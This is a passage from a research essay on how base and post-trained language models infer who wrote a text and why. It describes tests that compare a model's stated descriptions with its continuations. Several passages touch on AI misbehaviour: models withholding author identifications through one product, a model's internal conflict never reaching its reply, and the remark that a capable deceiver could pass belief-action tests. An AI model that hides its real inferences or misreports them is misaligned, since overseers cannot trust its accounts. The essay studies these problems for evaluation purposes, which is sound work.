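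To test whether the training data explains the difference, Laubrock trained OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments on news articles. The added judgments raised its score from 48% to 94% on the newspaper segments and from 47% to 84% on the textbook summaries. They lowered its score on the chat messages from 51% to 34%, apparently because features that mark AI-written news are more typical of people in chat. The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official training, so the cause of that decline is still unknown. But the experiment is evidence against any simple rule that tuning makes models worse at judging where a text came from.

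### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose that a base model names an author and its tuned version does not.

Post-training may have destroyed the ability. If so, the tuned model should still fail when the tester offers a list of names, gives worked examples or allows more reasoning. A classifier trained on the tuned model's internal states should also do worse than one trained on the base model's. Laubrock's classifiers typically ordered 83% of pairs correctly for the chat messages, 97% for the newspaper segments and over 99% for the textbook summaries, far more than the models did in their own answers. In four of the six model families, the classifiers became less accurate on some of the texts after post-training, so there was some loss. However, the classifiers' success doesn't show that the network could use the information, because simple word counts worked about as well.

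A model that needs to reason before it can recall something can also look as if it has lost the ability. Desai and colleagues found that, among Reddit accounts Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, it named 8% at low reasoning effort and 38% at maximum effort. On very familiar accounts, effort made almost no difference. A base model completing a byline has no chance to reason first, so if either the base or the instruction-tuned model does better, the difference may come partly from how much computation each was allowed.

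The model may instead be **unwilling** to answer. If so, its refusals should depend on the product, the wording or the sensitivity of the request, even when the text is equally easy to identify. When Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer to 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and to 14 through the developer interface. The model and the comments were the same, so lost ability can't explain the difference. Unwillingness also fits the cases where Opus 4.8 named an author only after persuasion. It fits less well where the model agreed to guess and produced twenty wrong names, unless it was withholding the right one.

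**Caution** about uncertain guesses can produce the same silence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and a refusal scores zero. A model that gives its best candidate a probability *p* should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong name is penalized as much as a correct one is rewarded, a model should name an author only when its confidence is above 50%. A base model that assigns an author a 30% probability will still write that name in about three bylines out of ten, while a tuned model with the same information may decline every time. If the tuned model declines out of caution, its refusals should be concentrated on the harder texts, and asking for a best guess should recover many correct names. Refusals over privacy should depend more on who the person is.

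Desai and colleagues asked the model for its best answer, even when it was unsure, and for its confidence in that answer. On the public texts, Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17% and its accuracy was 27%. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. A tester who dismissed every answer with a stated confidence below 50% would have discarded many correct ones.

The last explanation is that the **inferred situation** has changed. Because a tuned model predicts the Assistant's reply, it may never make the prediction that a base model makes when it completes a byline. One can test this by keeping the model and the text the same and changing only the format around the text. Laubrock's tuned models ordered about 43% of pairs correctly with the plain prompt and 40% with their usual chat format. The base models averaged 52%, so most of the decline appeared without any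 chat format.

This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a tuned model may treat even a plain question as a request to an assistant. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and tuned versions of two models. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states computed while reading the text made no difference, but swapping those computed afterward, at the question and answer prompt, transferred most or all of the change. In the earlier layers of one model, the text states also carried part of the change. The result suggests that both versions process the text in much the same way but process the question differently.

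Most tuned models also responded more strongly to background information than base models did. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two versions. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, and five of the six tuned models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Tuned models' log-odds were more extreme in general, which explains some of this difference. Laubrock speculates that tuned models also treat the stated percentage as a hint about the expected answer. If a tester tells a tuned model "this is probably from a newspaper", the model may repeat that guess with too much confidence.

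The explanations can overlap. Claude Code's instructions describe a coding job, so a request to unmask a Reddit user may look more out of place there than in a bare prompt. The model would then be refusing because it is unwilling, with its unwillingness depending on the situation it has inferred.

### Assistant reactions while the user is still speaking

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that post-training changes what a model prepares to say while it reads. They compared a production Claude model with its base model, using a method that lists the words an internal state tends to make the model say, now or later.

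In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and adds that the pain is gone. Gurnee and colleagues examined each model's internal state partway through that remark, before the user had asked for anything. In the tuned model, the leading words included "safe" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. In the base model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The base model's words followed the user's sentence, while the tuned model's already reflected an assessment that the Assistant might give in reply.

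The same thing happened with nine prompts in which a user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Both models expressed sympathy, and both had words such as "sorry" and "grief" near the top of the list by the time they replied. In the tuned model, these words tended to appear earlier, during the user's message. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a tuned model no longer needs to predict the user's next word, which frees its internal states at those positions for the Assistant's reply.

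The tuned model also represented its own role. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to play one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turn. Neither word did when the model played its default character, or in the base model given the same transcripts. A tuned model's inferred situation can therefore include both an Assistant and the character that the Assistant is playing, so a description that mentions only the character would be incomplete.

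Some of what a model represents internally never reaches its output. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of a model's answer so that it chose an option the model had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the model's internal state. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option, so a tester reading only the reply would have seen no sign of the conflict.

These results come from small sets of prompts on one company's models, and the method finds only concepts that fit in a single token. They don't show that the tuned model lost information about who wrote the text. Laubrock's results suggest that much of this information remains available in smaller models. Gurnee and colleagues add that the thoughts a model is closest to putting into words are increasingly the Assistant's.

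### What to compare a description with

A tuned model's replies to a pasted passage can depend both on where the passage came from and on why the user sent it. Suppose a user sends the harbour sentence as a chat message, and the model says that the user probably wants help with the opening of a novel. We can test this description by checking whether the model's replies fit it, for instance by offering advice on pace or asking about the characters. The description can be faithful to those replies even if the same model, given the sentence as raw text, would continue it with "Police said".

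Raw continuation is the right comparison when someone will use the model to continue documents, as Hubinger and colleagues propose doing to get research out of a predictor. The author a base model names in a byline should likewise be checked against the same model's continuations. Even an accurate name is poor evidence about what a tuned version has inferred in a chat.

Even when the prompt is raw text, a tuned model's writing can be a misleading standard for judging what it says about that text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared older models' output with human texts along several dimensions of style. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, while the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave some quite different texts almost the same stylistic profile. A tuned model might therefore identify an author correctly and still continue the passage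 in its own usual style. A fair test of what post-training changed compares a base model with its own tuned version, using the same text and prompt. For a deployed assistant, it is better to ask separately where the passage came from and what the user wants, and to check both answers against the assistant's replies.

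## How to check an answer against the model's continuations

Suppose a model's answer gives an 80% chance that the harbour sentence comes from a news report and a 20% chance that it comes from a novel. A tester can check whether those percentages describe the model's predictions by giving the same model the sentence without a question and studying the text it generates next. Five tests use this approach, and none needs access to the network's internal states.

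| Test | What the tester compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Continuations with and without the description in the prompt | Samples |
| Mixture | How often a feature occurs, and how often the stated percentages say it should | Samples with and without labels |
| Reverse likelihood | The stated percentages, and how well each situation predicts the text | Probabilities of supplied text |
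| Cue editing | Shifts in the description and in the continuations after a small edit | Samples or probabilities |
| Belief and action | Stated beliefs and choices across many texts | Samples, and texts of known origin |

Two long continuations are almost never identical, so the tester counts how often continuations have some feature *F*. In the example below, a continuation has *F* if the next sentence follows the thoughts or movements of one private individual. A sentence about a girl at a window would qualify, but a police statement would not.

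The tester should write down this rule before reading any continuations, since it is easy to pick a rule afterwards that gives the expected result. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also fixes its grouping of responses in advance, because a model assigns probabilities to token strings and the researcher wants probabilities for something broader. The paper points out that those probabilities depend on how the same evidence is presented. Line breaks and quotation marks should therefore match across prompts.

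Two batches of continuations from the same prompt will also differ by chance. If *F* occurs in about 42% of continuations, the difference between its rates in two batches of 100 has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

### Substitution

If a model's predictions already treat a text as a news report, adding the words "news report" to the prompt should make little difference. Write *d* for the description and place it before the text *x*. The test measures

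$$\Delta_F = p(F \mid d, x) - p(F \mid x).$$

If a description is faithful and complete, adding it as a label changes the rate of every feature the tester tries by close to zero. Suppose feature *F* occurs in 42% of the model's unlabelled continuations, 10% of those labelled as news and 50% of those labelled as a novel. The news label changes the rate by 32 percentage points and the novel label by 8, so the model's favoured answer, a news report, fails the test badly.

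Adding an uninformative description to the prompt, such as "This is a piece of English prose", would leave the continuations unchanged, so it would easily pass the test. To catch this, the tester can remove the original clue and check whether the description has the same effect on the continuations as the clue did.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with invented words. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained only that word's internal representation. After training, a request for an answer of that kind produced, say, single-sentence replies. They then asked the model what the word meant and put its reply into the prompt in place of the word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the behavioural gap that the description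 closes:

$$G = \frac{s(d) - s_0}{s_1 - s_0},$$

where *s*(*d*) measures the behaviour with the description in the prompt, *s*₀ measures the model's ordinary behaviour, and *s*₁ measures the examples that taught it the word. Across seven concepts, the model's longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the invented words themselves. The average hides a clear failure. One word made the model use "like" very often, and the model's description of that word closed only 32% of the gap, while the word closed 103%.

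A description can also pass for reasons that a human reader would not guess. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack", an example of what they call a machine-only synonym. Requests for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The description worked on both models but would have misled anyone who read it as English. Rewording a description helps to detect this problem. If "a regional news report" reproduces the continuations and "a story from a local paper" does not, the match probably doesn't depend on the phrase's ordinary meaning.

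Removing the harbour sentence also removes the boats and the darkness. No description of a genre could restore that subject matter, so the tester has to compare the continuations on features that depend on the kind of document.

### The mixture test

One label can't express a divided prediction, and the model in the example gave percentages. The mixture formula turns those percentages into a forecast of how often *F* should occur:

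$$p(F \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(F \mid x, z).$$

The tester takes *p*(*z* | *x*) from the model's statement and measures the other quantities. In labelled continuations, *p*(*F* | *x*, *z*) is 10% for news and 50% for a novel. If the model's statement is correct, *F* should occur in 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 18% of unlabelled continuations, but it occurs in 42%.

Run backwards, the same equation gives the weight *w* on a novel that would fit the model's behaviour:

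$$w = \frac{0.42 - 0.10}{0.50 - 0.10} = 0.80.$$

The model writes as if a novel were four times as likely as a news report, which is the reverse of its stated answer. This also explains why the novel label moved the rate by 8 points in the substitution test. The model already gave a novel 80% probability, and the label removes the 20% it gave to other possibilities.

With 100 continuations from each of the three prompts, the gap between 18% and 42% is more than four standard errors, so the tester can reject the stated percentages. The implied weight of 80% is much less precise, with a standard error of about 16 points. Quadrupling the samples would halve that error, and using a feature that separates the two labels more sharply would also reduce it.

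Now suppose the unlabelled rate had been 60%. No weighting of the two situations can produce that, because any mixture of 10% and 50% lies between them. Either the list omits a situation in which *F* is more common, such as a memoir, or the labels change something besides the situation. The words "news report" might make the model write in a clipped news-agency style that it would not have used for most news stories. A neutral label such as "Text:" can serve as a control. If it lowers the rate from 60% to 45%, part of the problem is having any label at all.

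The same problem can exist even when the rate is inside the range, so a second feature is worth checking. Let *G* mean that the next sentence quotes an official, and suppose it occurs in 60% of continuations labelled news and 5% of those labelled novel. If *G* occurs in 16% of unlabelled continuations, the implied weight on a novel is again 80%. If it occurs in 38%, the implied weight is 40%, which contradicts the 80% from the first feature even though each rate looks acceptable alone.

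Such a contradiction may mean that the model doesn't average over situations as the formula assumes. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula is exact if hidden tasks generated the training text, as Jiao and colleagues assume, and the network reaches the lowest possible prediction error on that text. A real network trained on such data only approximates the result. The paper's experiments use simple artificial sequences, which are very different from news and novels. A large failure in the mixture test is good evidence against the combination of the stated percentages and the tester's list and labels, but it doesn't show which of these is wrong.

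It is tempting to save effort by asking the model for every number, including how often novels would continue in a given way. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether such answers at least agree with each other. One item gives reports from three sources on whether a textile plant will close, along with some of the sources' track records. The correct probability that one source, a gazette, is careful works out at 26%. The plant closes with probability 11% if it is and 37% if it isn't, which makes 31% overall. Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate calls and measured the disagreement in log-odds:

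$$r = \operatorname{logit} \hat p(X) - \operatorname{logit} \sum_z \hat p(z)\, \hat p(X \mid z).$$

The average size of *r* was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, both equivalent to less than two percentage points, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the same scale, the gap between 18% and 42% in the harbour example is 1.19. A gap of that size would be large if the only problem were that the model's stated numbers didn't add up.

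Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate answers that change with the wording from judgments that stay inconsistent across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average disagreement, 0.26. Most of GLM's disagreement varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Asking Gemini again would not help, because its disagreement persisted across wordings.

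Consistent answers don't establish faithfulness. A model could say there is an 80% chance that the text is a news report, correctly describe how news reports and novels continue, and add these up to predict that 18% of its continuations will follow private individuals, when 42% of them actually do. Potash compares only numbers that the model states, but the mixture test needs at least one side of the comparison to come from the model's behaviour.

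### Reverse likelihood

The metadata headers described earlier can also check an answer the model has already given. Scoring the text after each header supplies the likelihoods in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(z_1 \mid x)}{p(z_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid z_1)}{p(x \mid z_2)} \times \frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)}.$$

Suppose the harbour sentence's log probability is 3 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher after a header for fiction than after one for news. The sentence is then *e*³, or about 20, times as probable under fiction. If novels are a quarter as common as news reports to begin with, the odds in favour of a novel are about 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%.

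This is close to the 80% from the mixture test, which measures how well the model predicts the sentence itself, while this method uses what the model writes after it. Because the two methods use different data, their agreement makes the stated 20% less plausible. The stated figure also matches the starting odds of 1 to 4, so the model may have answered with the general frequency of novels and ignored the sentence.

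As before, the result depends on the starting odds, and would be 50% at odds of 1 to 20. A tester can estimate these odds from the probability the model assigns to each header at the start of a document, but many novels have no header, and an assistant's prompts rarely contain either kind of document in that form. Reporting the likelihood ratio alongside the final percentage is therefore safer.

Small errors also add up with length. If a header raises each token's log-probability by 0.01 nats for an irrelevant reason such as punctuation, a 300-token passage gains 3 nats. So long passages tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 whether or not the header is a fair test.

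The wording around a text can change the probabilities a model assigns to it. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 animal subjects, then measured the probabilities of the same words after other prompts. Token probabilities changed by 0.010 on average when the new prompt was another request to write the poem, and by 0.034 when it asked for a rating of the poem. The pattern held across further wordings, with differences of at most 0.024 between requests to write and at least 0.028 between a request to write and a request to rate.

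The subject and the poem were identical throughout, so the change came from the role the prompt gave the text. Comparing "Write a news report" with "Here is an extract from a novel" would mix that effect with the effect of genre, so the prompts for all candidates should be identical except for the name of the situation. The tester can also replace the names with examples, by putting a real news report or a page of a real novel before the text. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) did this with samples of authors' earlier writing in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*. Using the output probabilities of Llama-3-70B, they picked the right author out of ten 85% of the time.

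Even with well-matched prompts, reverse likelihood and direct answers can disagree because models don't update by as much as Bayes' rule requires. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured updates in base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one item, the model completes "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, with or without an earlier remark that the speaker prefers "social observers". They compared how much the remark shifted the odds between the two names with the shift Bayes' rule implies from the probability of the remark given each name.

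Across 6,460 comparisons, the two shifts were clearly related, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.75 and higher values in larger models. But the actual shift was always too small. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged about 0.46 of the shift Bayes' rule required. If a model followed that slope exactly on the harbour sentence, 3 nats of evidence would move its direct answer by 1.4 nats, from 20% to about 50%, while reverse likelihood gave 83%. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain the shortfall. They suspect it is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were compared with the short names.

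Their headline score is a correlation, so a model that always updated by half the right amount would still score perfectly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the score to stated beliefs and to beliefs read from internal states, and treats it as a measure of self-consistency. A high score means that a model responds to evidence in the right direction and proportion, but every percentage it states could still be wrong.

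### Cue editing

The tester can change one clue and see whether the description and the continuations change together, instead of checking whether the stated percentages are right. In the harbour sentence, "at 9.40 on Tuesday night" seems to suggest news, so the tester replaces it with "that night" and repeats both measurements in fresh contexts.

Suppose the stated probability of a novel rises from 20% to 60%, while the rate of *F* rises from 42% to 46%. If the labelled rates are still 10% and 50%, the weight implied by the continuations has risen from 80% to 90%. In log-odds, the stated probability rose by 1.8 and the implied weight by 0.8, so the clock time affected the model's answer more than twice as much as it affected its predictions. The labelled rates need measuring again on the edited text, since the edit could make *F* more common in both genres.

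Where a service gives access to token probabilities, scoring one fixed continuation is more precise than counting features. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) gives a suitable formula. For a continuation *y* and two versions of the prompt, *x* with the clue and *x*′ without it, the shift is

$$\Phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\big].$$

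Both terms use the same earlier tokens of the continuation. If the model wrote freely after each prompt, the two texts would soon diverge, and later differences would reflect both the clue and what the model had already written. Suppose a paragraph that begins "Police said" has a log-probability of −70 after the original sentence and −72 after the edited one. The clock time then makes that paragraph about 7.4 (*e*²) times as probable.

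Editing works better than the mixture test when a model's stated percentages are consistently too low or too high, because a constant error in log-odds cancels out when the tester looks only at changes. For the same reason, a description can pass every editing test and still be wrong about the overall balance between news and novel.

The test needs a control edit, such as changing three missing boats to four. This should barely change the description or the continuations. If it changes both substantially, the test is picking up general sensitivity to wording. Few edits change only one thing. Removing the clock time, for example, also makes the sentence shorter and the date less exact, so several different edits that all remove signs of news are more convincing than one.

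Any competent reader would also be more likely to guess "novel" once the time was removed, so a shift in the same direction isn't evidence of privileged access. To test for privileged access, researchers have to change the network's internal state without changing the text.

### Stated beliefs and choices

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) look for a mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its actions across many medical cases. For each patient description *x*, they ask the model for the probability of some condition *θ* and, in a separate context, for an action *a*, such as making a diagnosis or deferring. They know whether each patient has the condition. They then ask whether a sensible decision-maker who truly held the stated probabilities could have acted as the model did.

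Their standard of "sensible" is deliberately loose. Definition 1 covers any agent whose probabilities of taking each action solve

$$q(x) \in \arg\max_{\lambda} \Big\{ \sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta P_S(\theta \mid x)\, u(a, \theta) - C(\lambda) \Big\}.$$

Here *P_S* is the agent's real belief, *u*(*a*, *θ*) is the value of an action in a given state, and *λ* ranges over ways of dividing probability among the actions. *C* is a strictly convex function that allows for noise, caution or a reluctance to depart from a default policy. The tester doesn't need to know *u* or *C*, but the relative value of at least two actions must change between cases. The values must not depend directly on *x*, because then preferences alone could explain any behaviour.

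Two testable conditions follow. Proposition 1 says that the stated belief must contain all the information about *θ* that the agent uses when it acts:

$$a \perp \theta \mid P_E(\theta \mid x),$$

where *P_E* is the belief the model states. Once the tester knows the stated belief, the action should be no further help in predicting the truth. Applied to text, *θ* could be whether an opening sentence comes from a novel, and the action could be whether the model's continuation has feature *F*. Take 200 sentences for which a model states a 20% probability of a novel. Suppose 40 of them really are from novels, so the statement is perfectly calibrated. If 22 of the 50 sentences that the model continues with *F* are from novels, but only 18 of the other 150 are, the rates are 44% and 12%. The continuations distinguish novels from news among sentences that received identical descriptions. In Yamin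 and colleagues' phrase, the agent must "know more than they say".

The second condition is that beliefs must guide actions. Proposition 2 states it as cyclic monotonicity. For any series of beliefs *b*₁, …, *b_M* that returns to its start,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} q(b_m) \cdot \big(v(b_m) - v(b_{m+1})\big) \ge 0,$$

where *v*(*b*) lists the expected value of each action under belief *b*. In other words, the agent could not do better overall by exchanging the choices it makes under one belief for those it makes under another. With only two possible states, Proposition 3 reduces this to a simpler rule. As the stated probability of a novel rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the text is a novel. The tester doesn't know those values, so the authors sort the stated beliefs into five groups and let a computer search for any values that make the shift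 go the right way from each group to the next. Proposition 4 guarantees that the search finds such values whenever they exist.

Proposition 5 then shows that if both conditions hold, some agent of roughly the kind in Definition 1 could hold the stated beliefs and produce exactly the same data. A tester who sees only outputs, and assumes nothing about the model's preferences, can't require more than these two conditions. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a pass therefore means only that the test has failed to refute the stated belief. A sufficiently capable deceiver could satisfy both conditions. The first condition alone is even weaker, since an agent that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies it.

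They also check for consistency across tasks. A model's belief about a text's origin should stay the same when the reason for asking changes, even if the best action changes. They test this by repeating the question and warning the model that its answer will be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. Models in their medical tests often failed to meet the first condition, though the strongest missed it by small margins.

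Continuing a text is an awkward action to test with this framework. A sentence that already mentions a named woman makes *F* more likely in both news and fiction, and such sentences may also be more common in novels. If the model's stated probabilities give that clue too little weight, its continuations will carry extra information about the origin, and the first condition will fail even when the model acts on its stated belief. The tester could avoid much of this problem by asking for a choice that depends only on the kind of document, such as whether to send each passage to a news archive or a fiction library, although this differs from ordinary continuation.

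The second condition has a different weakness. It checks the direction of a change but not its size. In the harbour example, the labelled rates imply that *F* should rise from 14% to 46% as the stated probability of a novel goes from 10% to 90%. A rise from 40% to 42% would satisfy Yamin and colleagues' rule but would fail the mixture test.

### Long continuations drift

Longer continuations offer more features to count, but the later parts are progressively weaker evidence of what the model inferred from the prompt. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt loses its influence. The title refers to a result in physics, often summed up as "black holes have no hair", that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

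Xiang gave small open models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and compared the internal states along that text. The difference between the states shrank roughly as *t*^−α, where *t* is the number of tokens into the text. Beyond the first layers of trained models, α was typically between 0.55 and 0.7. With α at 0.6, the difference falls about twelvefold between the 16th token and the 1,024th. The main cause is that a prompt of fixed length gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows.

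The theorem itself says that, under two technical conditions, the difference can't exceed a constant times

$$\frac{P\,(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

for large *t*, where *P* is the length of the prompt and *L* the number of layers. For trained networks the constant is enormous, and the bound says nothing useful at the lengths Xiang measured. The exponents above are measurements, and the theorem doesn't predict them.

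The word "conditional" in the title matters because the theorem holds the later text fixed. When a model writes freely, the prompt shapes the first sentences, and those sentences shape the rest. Xiang ran a small test of this with three scenes and two models of under a billion parameters. After 512 tokens, a classifier given a short window of the text could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% and 84% accuracy where chance was 50%. It could no longer detect the prompt's genre, a paraphrase or a changed detail. Larger models may well sustain a genre for longer. In the rescored poems, the prompt's effect on output probabilities fades in a similar way. In the curve Marklová and colleagues fitted for Llama, the effect of asking for a rating instead of a poem halved between the 10th token and the 100th, but in two of their other models the effect levelled off without disappearing.

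Drift is especially harmful to the mixture test because the labels also have less effect on later sentences. If *F* occurs in 10% and 50% of first sentences under the two labels, it might occur in 28% and 32% of twentieth sentences. An error of 5 points in the unlabelled rate would then move the implied weight by 125 points. A long continuation is also closer to one observation than to many, because once the model has written "Police said", the next few pages mostly depend on that first draw. A hundred openings of one or two sentences therefore give more information than ten of several pages.

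### Different situations, same text

Short openings have a drawback too, because several situations can make the same first sentences likely. If the list also includes a true-crime book, and *F* occurs in 30% of continuations with that label, the observed 42% fits both a mix of 80% novel and 20% news and a mix of 60% novel and 40% true crime (0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42). One feature can determine the proportions of two situations, but three situations require at least two features whose frequencies vary across the labels in different ways.

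Some pairs are even harder to tell apart. A novel can open with a page of invented newspaper copy, and its second sentence might begin "Police said", as in a real report. The two continuations would differ only once the newspaper page ended and the story began. By then, the model's own text may influence what it writes next more than the harbour sentence does.

When two descriptions of the situation predict the next paragraph equally well, the tester can sometimes tell them apart by writing the rest of the newspaper page by hand, placing it after the harbour sentence, and asking what comes next. But this tests a longer prompt, and the added text is new evidence. The difference between the descriptions may not matter to someone who needs only the next paragraph, but it matters a good deal to someone who plans to have the model write the whole document. If no test separates the two descriptions,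 the tester should report both.

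## What comparisons of stated descriptions with behaviour have found

The percentages in the harbour example were invented. Few studies ask a real model who wrote a text, where and why, and then compare the answer with the model's continuations. Desai and colleagues came close when they had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, but it worked from a username rather than a text. Other researchers have compared behaviour with different kinds of statement, such as a rule the model seems to follow, the probability of a diagnosis, or a remark that the model is being tested. These statements also concern something the prompt doesn't state, so the comparisons give some idea of how inaccurate a description of an inferred situation might be.

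### Rules inferred from examples

A model given a few labelled examples can often label the next one correctly without being told the rule. The rule, like a text's author or genre, is a hidden fact about how the text was produced, but it is easier to study because the experimenter chose it.

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 four sets of such puzzles. In one set, MiniSCAN, the model saw 14 invented commands with their translations into sequences of actions, and had to translate new commands. GPT-4 either answered the new items directly or wrote a rule, which a separate program then applied to them.

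| Puzzle | Correct when GPT-4 answered directly | Correct when a program applied GPT-4's first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects set off a machine | 64% | 78% |
| Invented commands (MiniSCAN) | 62% | 77% |
| Changes to lists of numbers | 65% | 52% |
| Changes to small grids | 33% | 6% |

If GPT-4's direct answers had followed the rule it wrote down, the two columns would match. The gap between them is the minimum share of items on which the two sets of answers differed, which was 27% for the grid puzzles. In the first two rows, GPT-4 wrote better rules than its direct answers reflected. In the last two, its direct answers showed some skill that its written rules didn't capture. Part of the shortfall in the last two rows may come from GPT-4 having to turn its rules into computer code, but Qiu and colleagues inspected the programs and found that they often represented the rules faithfully.

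The rules improved when the program reported their mistakes and GPT-4 revised them. On MiniSCAN, the revised rules solved more than 80% of the puzzles completely, but that figure fell to almost zero when GPT-4 had to apply the same rules itself. So a correct description can fail the substitution test, in which a model has to act on its own description, because the model can't follow it. "A news report" is easy to follow, but a paragraph of detailed conditions may not be.

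Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, made sure that a model's labels fitted a rule before asking it to state the rule. Their texts were strings of five words, labelled true or false by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". To check that the models weren't following a similar but different rule, they also tested them on altered strings, for example with "cat" changed to "gato" or "receive" misspelled. They accepted any stated rule that closely described the model's labels, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind.

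Each model was tested on the three rules it applied best. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both labelled about 90% or more of the altered strings according to those rules. But GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4. Given a choice between the right rule and a wrong one, GPT-3 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 chose correctly every time.

More training didn't close GPT-3's gap between applying rules and stating them. Sherburn and colleagues trained it until it applied ten rules with over 90% accuracy, on both ordinary and altered strings, but it stated none correctly in 200 attempts. After they also trained it on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten rules. GPT-3 was a base model and GPT-4 had been tuned to follow instructions, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

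GPT-3's failures show that a model can act on an inference it can't state. GPT-4's successes are harder to interpret. The labelled examples were in the prompt, so when asked for the rule, GPT-4 could have worked it out from them without reporting whatever had produced its labels. Even when a stated rule matches all the observed behaviour, the model may be following a different one. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model following the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" would give the same labels as one following "contains 'lizard'" until someone tested the invented word.

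Both studies tested models that are several generations old, using arbitrary rules. Genres and kinds of author have familiar names and appear throughout the training data, so a current model can probably state "a regional news report" more easily than a rule about five-word strings. This makes the model more likely to give a sensible answer, but not one that is more faithful to what it inferred.

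### Habits and words learned in training

A model can't work out a rule from the prompt if the evidence for it appeared only in training. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on risky betting strategies also gave different probabilities to descriptions of that behaviour, such as the word "risky". The descriptions were mostly fixed in advance, so the study is stronger evidence that a model can recognise a learned habit than that it can describe one in its own words.

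Hewitt and colleagues ran a freer test with invented words that they had taught to Gemma-3-4B-IT. An outside reader could not tell what these words meant from the words alone. The researchers asked Gemma twelve open questions about each word, such as what characterised responses of that kind. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction, which then replaced the word in the prompt.

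The averages given earlier, 83% of the behavioural gap closed by the descriptions and 92% by the words, overstate how closely the descriptions matched the words. A faithful description should have the same effect as the word, so one with a larger effect is also inaccurate. The description of a word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, while the word closed 103%. For a word that made Gemma refuse requests, the description closed 76% and the word 95%. In the averages, the excess in the first case offsets part of the shortfall in others, including the word for frequent use of "like". For individual concepts, the effects of the description and the word differed by an average of 18 percentage points, twice the difference between the averages. Four of the seven descriptions came within 5 points of the word.

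One of those four was a word for long answers, which closed only 36% of the gap. Its description closed 39%. So the description matched the word's actual effect on Gemma rather than what the examples were supposed to teach, as a faithful description should. It is also possible that Gemma won't write much longer answers whatever the instruction.

Single words did much worse than full descriptions. Gemma's most common synonym for each invented word closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best synonym closed 39%. "Lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap for long answers, and "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter. Similarly, a tester who asks for a genre in one word may get an answer that sounds right but reproduces little of the inferred situation's effect on the model's behaviour.

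The full descriptions may not come entirely from Gemma. The questions used the invented word when asking for an answer, so the word also affected how Gemma wrote its replies. Gemini may have described the style of those replies, as an outside observer would, instead of what Gemma said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma used "like" more often in its answers.

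The method is closely relevant to inferred situations because it is a substitution test on a state that the visible text doesn't explain. The subject matter is less relevant, because the words controlled properties of an answer, such as how long it was or how much it flattered the user. Gemma's ability to describe them doesn't show that it could describe the author or setting it has inferred from a passage.

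### Probabilities and medical decisions

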